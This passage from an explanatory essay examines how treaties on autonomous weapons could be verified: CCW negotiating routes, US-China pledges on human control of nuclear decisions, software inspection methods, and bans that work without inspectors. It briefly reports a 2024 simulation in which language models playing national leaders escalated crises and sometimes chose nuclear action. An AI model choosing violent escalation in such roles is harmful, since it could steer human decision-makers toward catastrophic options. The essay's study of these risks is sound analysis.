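Supporters of a treaty could also use Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to negotiate a new protocol. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 parties ready to negotiate, one more than the 65 needed for a majority of the 128 parties. But CCW conferences normally adopt texts by consensus too, so Russia or the United States could block the result. States could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, though the largest military powers might stay away.

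### What the United States and China have said

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting, but they did not define human control or provide a way to check it.

The statement was probably easy to make because neither leader wanted a machine to take that decision. It covers only the final decision, which a president might make within minutes on the basis of a warning that software had compiled from satellite and radar data. The US Nuclear Posture Review of 2022 was broader, promising a human role in all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decision.

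The earlier steps matter because armed forces are automating them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe an American strategy called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which uses AI to help organise and analyse information for commanders. One of its five priorities is to integrate nuclear command and communication systems. They also recount a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Those models are old and a simulation differs from a real crisis, but a model with similar tendencies could influence a human decision through the options it presented.

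After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that they had agreed on human involvement in all military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would cover far more than nuclear launches, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included it. China said, in an account quoted by Catherine Thorbecke in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". A later government could dispute what the two leaders meant, or whether they agreed on anything specific about weapons.

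### One drone under two kinds of control

An inspector can count missiles but cannot tell from the outside of a weapon whether a human controls it. A drone with a camera, a radio and a small computer may send pictures to a pilot who picks each target. In minutes, its owner can install software that lets the same drone pick targets itself.

Many cases fall between the two. A pilot may choose a vehicle and let the software steer the last few hundred metres after jamming cuts the radio link, or a soldier may choose only the area. Asser Institute's *[Op-ed] “AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026) describes an attack near Bakhmut in Ukraine two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two combatants. A person had decided where to send the swarm but not whom it would kill. The drone maker said that AI had identified the targets: "We just launch it and we know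 everything will be dead".

The definition in the September text covers systems *capable* of finding and attacking a target without a human operator's intervention, so inspectors would not have to establish which mode a drone used on a given day. But almost any drone with enough computing power could acquire that capability through an update.

The definition also leaves unclear what an inspector should examine. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari notes that the final text covers weapons and components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required functional integration. In a military network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, another computer may confirm it as a target, and whichever weapon is nearest may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next. Sari thinks that even sensors that are not weapons might then need an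 Article 36 review. An inspector who examined only the weapon could miss the computer that chose the target.

A system that requires human approval for every strike may still leave the operator with little control. If software proposes a target every ten seconds and the operator approves nearly all of them, the records will show a human decision each time, but not whether the operator had enough time or information to disagree.

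### Inspecting the part that fires

*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a way to prove that AI does not control a weapon's use of force without inspecting all of its software. The proposal relies on the weapon being made up of many subsystems. Many experts have assumed that an inspector would need all the software, since an unread section could contain the forbidden program, but no army is likely to allow that.

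The state divides the weapon's software and hardware into two kinds of zone. Quarantine zones, such as the operating system, remain secret, and the inspector assumes that they contain AI. Verification zones are open to the inspector and include whatever controls the forbidden function. On a drone, the verification zone would include the firing mechanism. The inspector reads its code to see where it accepts commands from. If a command can come from the secret operating system, the drone fails, because AI might have sent the command. If the firing mechanism accepts commands only through an open channel from a pilot's console, the drone passes this part of the check.

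The console needs a verification zone too, because software on it might send the firing command without the pilot pressing the button. The method also cannot show whether a pilot merely approves whatever a targeting program suggests. A drone that flies into its target has no separate firing mechanism. Its steering delivers the explosive, so the verification zone would have to include much of the navigation software that the army wants to protect.

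Mittelsteadt's second method is to look for AI chips and trace what they are connected to. This takes less time than reading code, and investigators can use it on captured or wrecked drones. The Asser Institute mentions a Russian drone, steered by an Nvidia chip, that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. But a chip that helps a drone navigate without satellite signals may also be able to recognise people, so finding one does not prove that the drone chose its own targets.

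### After the inspectors leave

An inspection shows only how the weapon is built on the day of the visit. Mittelsteadt therefore suggests ways to detect later changes, such as comparing the digital fingerprint of the weapon's code with that of the approved code at each visit. But the army could still load forbidden software after the check, or keep it ready for the first day of a war. Frequent legitimate updates would also change the fingerprint, and inspectors would have to approve every new version.

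Another technique, obfuscation, rewrites code so that it works the same but is very hard to understand or alter. This protects approved software against tampering but may also make the software harder for inspectors to re-examine.

His most unusual proposal uses the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers emit while they run. A monitor attached to the weapon would learn the normal pattern and flag deviations that might indicate different code. The monitor would not need to read the code, but engineers would have to determine whether a deviation came from forbidden software, an ordinary update or an unusual mission. An army would also worry that the monitor could reveal secrets or help an enemy locate the weapon.

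Mittelsteadt describes these methods as possibilities for engineers to develop and expects that a determined state could deceive inspectors. He adopts a standard from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, under which verification must reveal a militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. Inspectors have time to notice missile production because it takes months or years, but they have almost no time if an army can make 50,000 drones autonomous overnight.

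### What later work adds

Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, contrast AI with the missiles covered by the American-Soviet treaty of the 1980s. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Experts on both sides could check such a measurement, and no software update could change the result. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Researchers who study models' internal workings cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

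The data-centre checks that researchers developed in 2025 and 2026 are better suited to military AI in fixed buildings, such as a program that recommends targets to a headquarters, than to AI on drones. But inspectors would need to re-run a sample of the program's work, and that sample would contain intelligence reports and target lists, which armies guard even more closely than companies guard customer data. A chip on a drone could sign a record of each strike order, but the drone's explosion would probably destroy the chip. A copy of the record might survive at the base, but the army that inspectors suspect would control it.

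Treaty-following agents would meet the same obstacle, because inspectors would still have to confirm that the approved software was the software in the weapon.

Fujimoto and Benz discuss confidence-building measures as another option, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without limiting weapons. For example, two governments could explain to each other how they test autonomous weapons, or warn each other before an exercise with drone swarms, without having to reveal their code. The exchange could prevent a misunderstanding, but a state could describe an excellent test procedure and not follow it.

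### Treaties without inspectors

Harack and colleagues, the Oxford group that proposed a jointly inspected data centre, found that detailed rules for mobile military devices face severe political barriers. This finding is convincing given the nature of the weapons. An enemy that knows how a drone recognises tanks can disguise its own more effectively, so an inspection could weaken the army that agreed to it. Drones are also small and easy to move, and soldiers use them up by the thousand.

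Supporters of a ban can answer that states have accepted arms treaties without such inspections. In 1995 the CCW's parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. That ban has no inspectors, and blinding lasers have not become a normal weapon of war. The 1997 mine ban relies mainly on states' own reports. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the United States, which has not joined, largely stopped using anti-personnel mines for many years.

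These treaties work because a clear ban makes a weapon harder to defend in public. Officers learn that it is illegal, manufacturers lose buyers, and allies may object to it. A ban on autonomous weapons could have similar effects in countries that care about their reputation for obeying the law, even if Russia and the United States stayed out.

The precedents have weaknesses, though. A mine remains in the ground as evidence, but a strike by an autonomous drone may leave the same wreckage as one by a piloted drone. Flying through heavy radio jamming doesn't prove that a drone is autonomous either, because a pilot may be controlling it through a fibre-optic cable. Norms also weaken when states think they need the weapon. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland withdrew from the mine ban because they feared being attacked too. Autonomous drones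 are already useful in that war, especially against jamming, so armies have a stronger reason to keep them than they had to keep blinding lasers.

A treaty without inspectors is therefore more realistic for autonomous weapons than a certificate, and the most suitable rules are those whose breach outsiders could recognise. A ban on weapons that attack people without a human choosing the target would give investigators something definite to look for in captured drones, intercepted orders and soldiers' testimony. Such evidence would usually emerge only after people had died. It could support a prosecution or sanctions, but a government could not use it to determine beforehand whether a neighbour's drones would attack without a human choosing the target.
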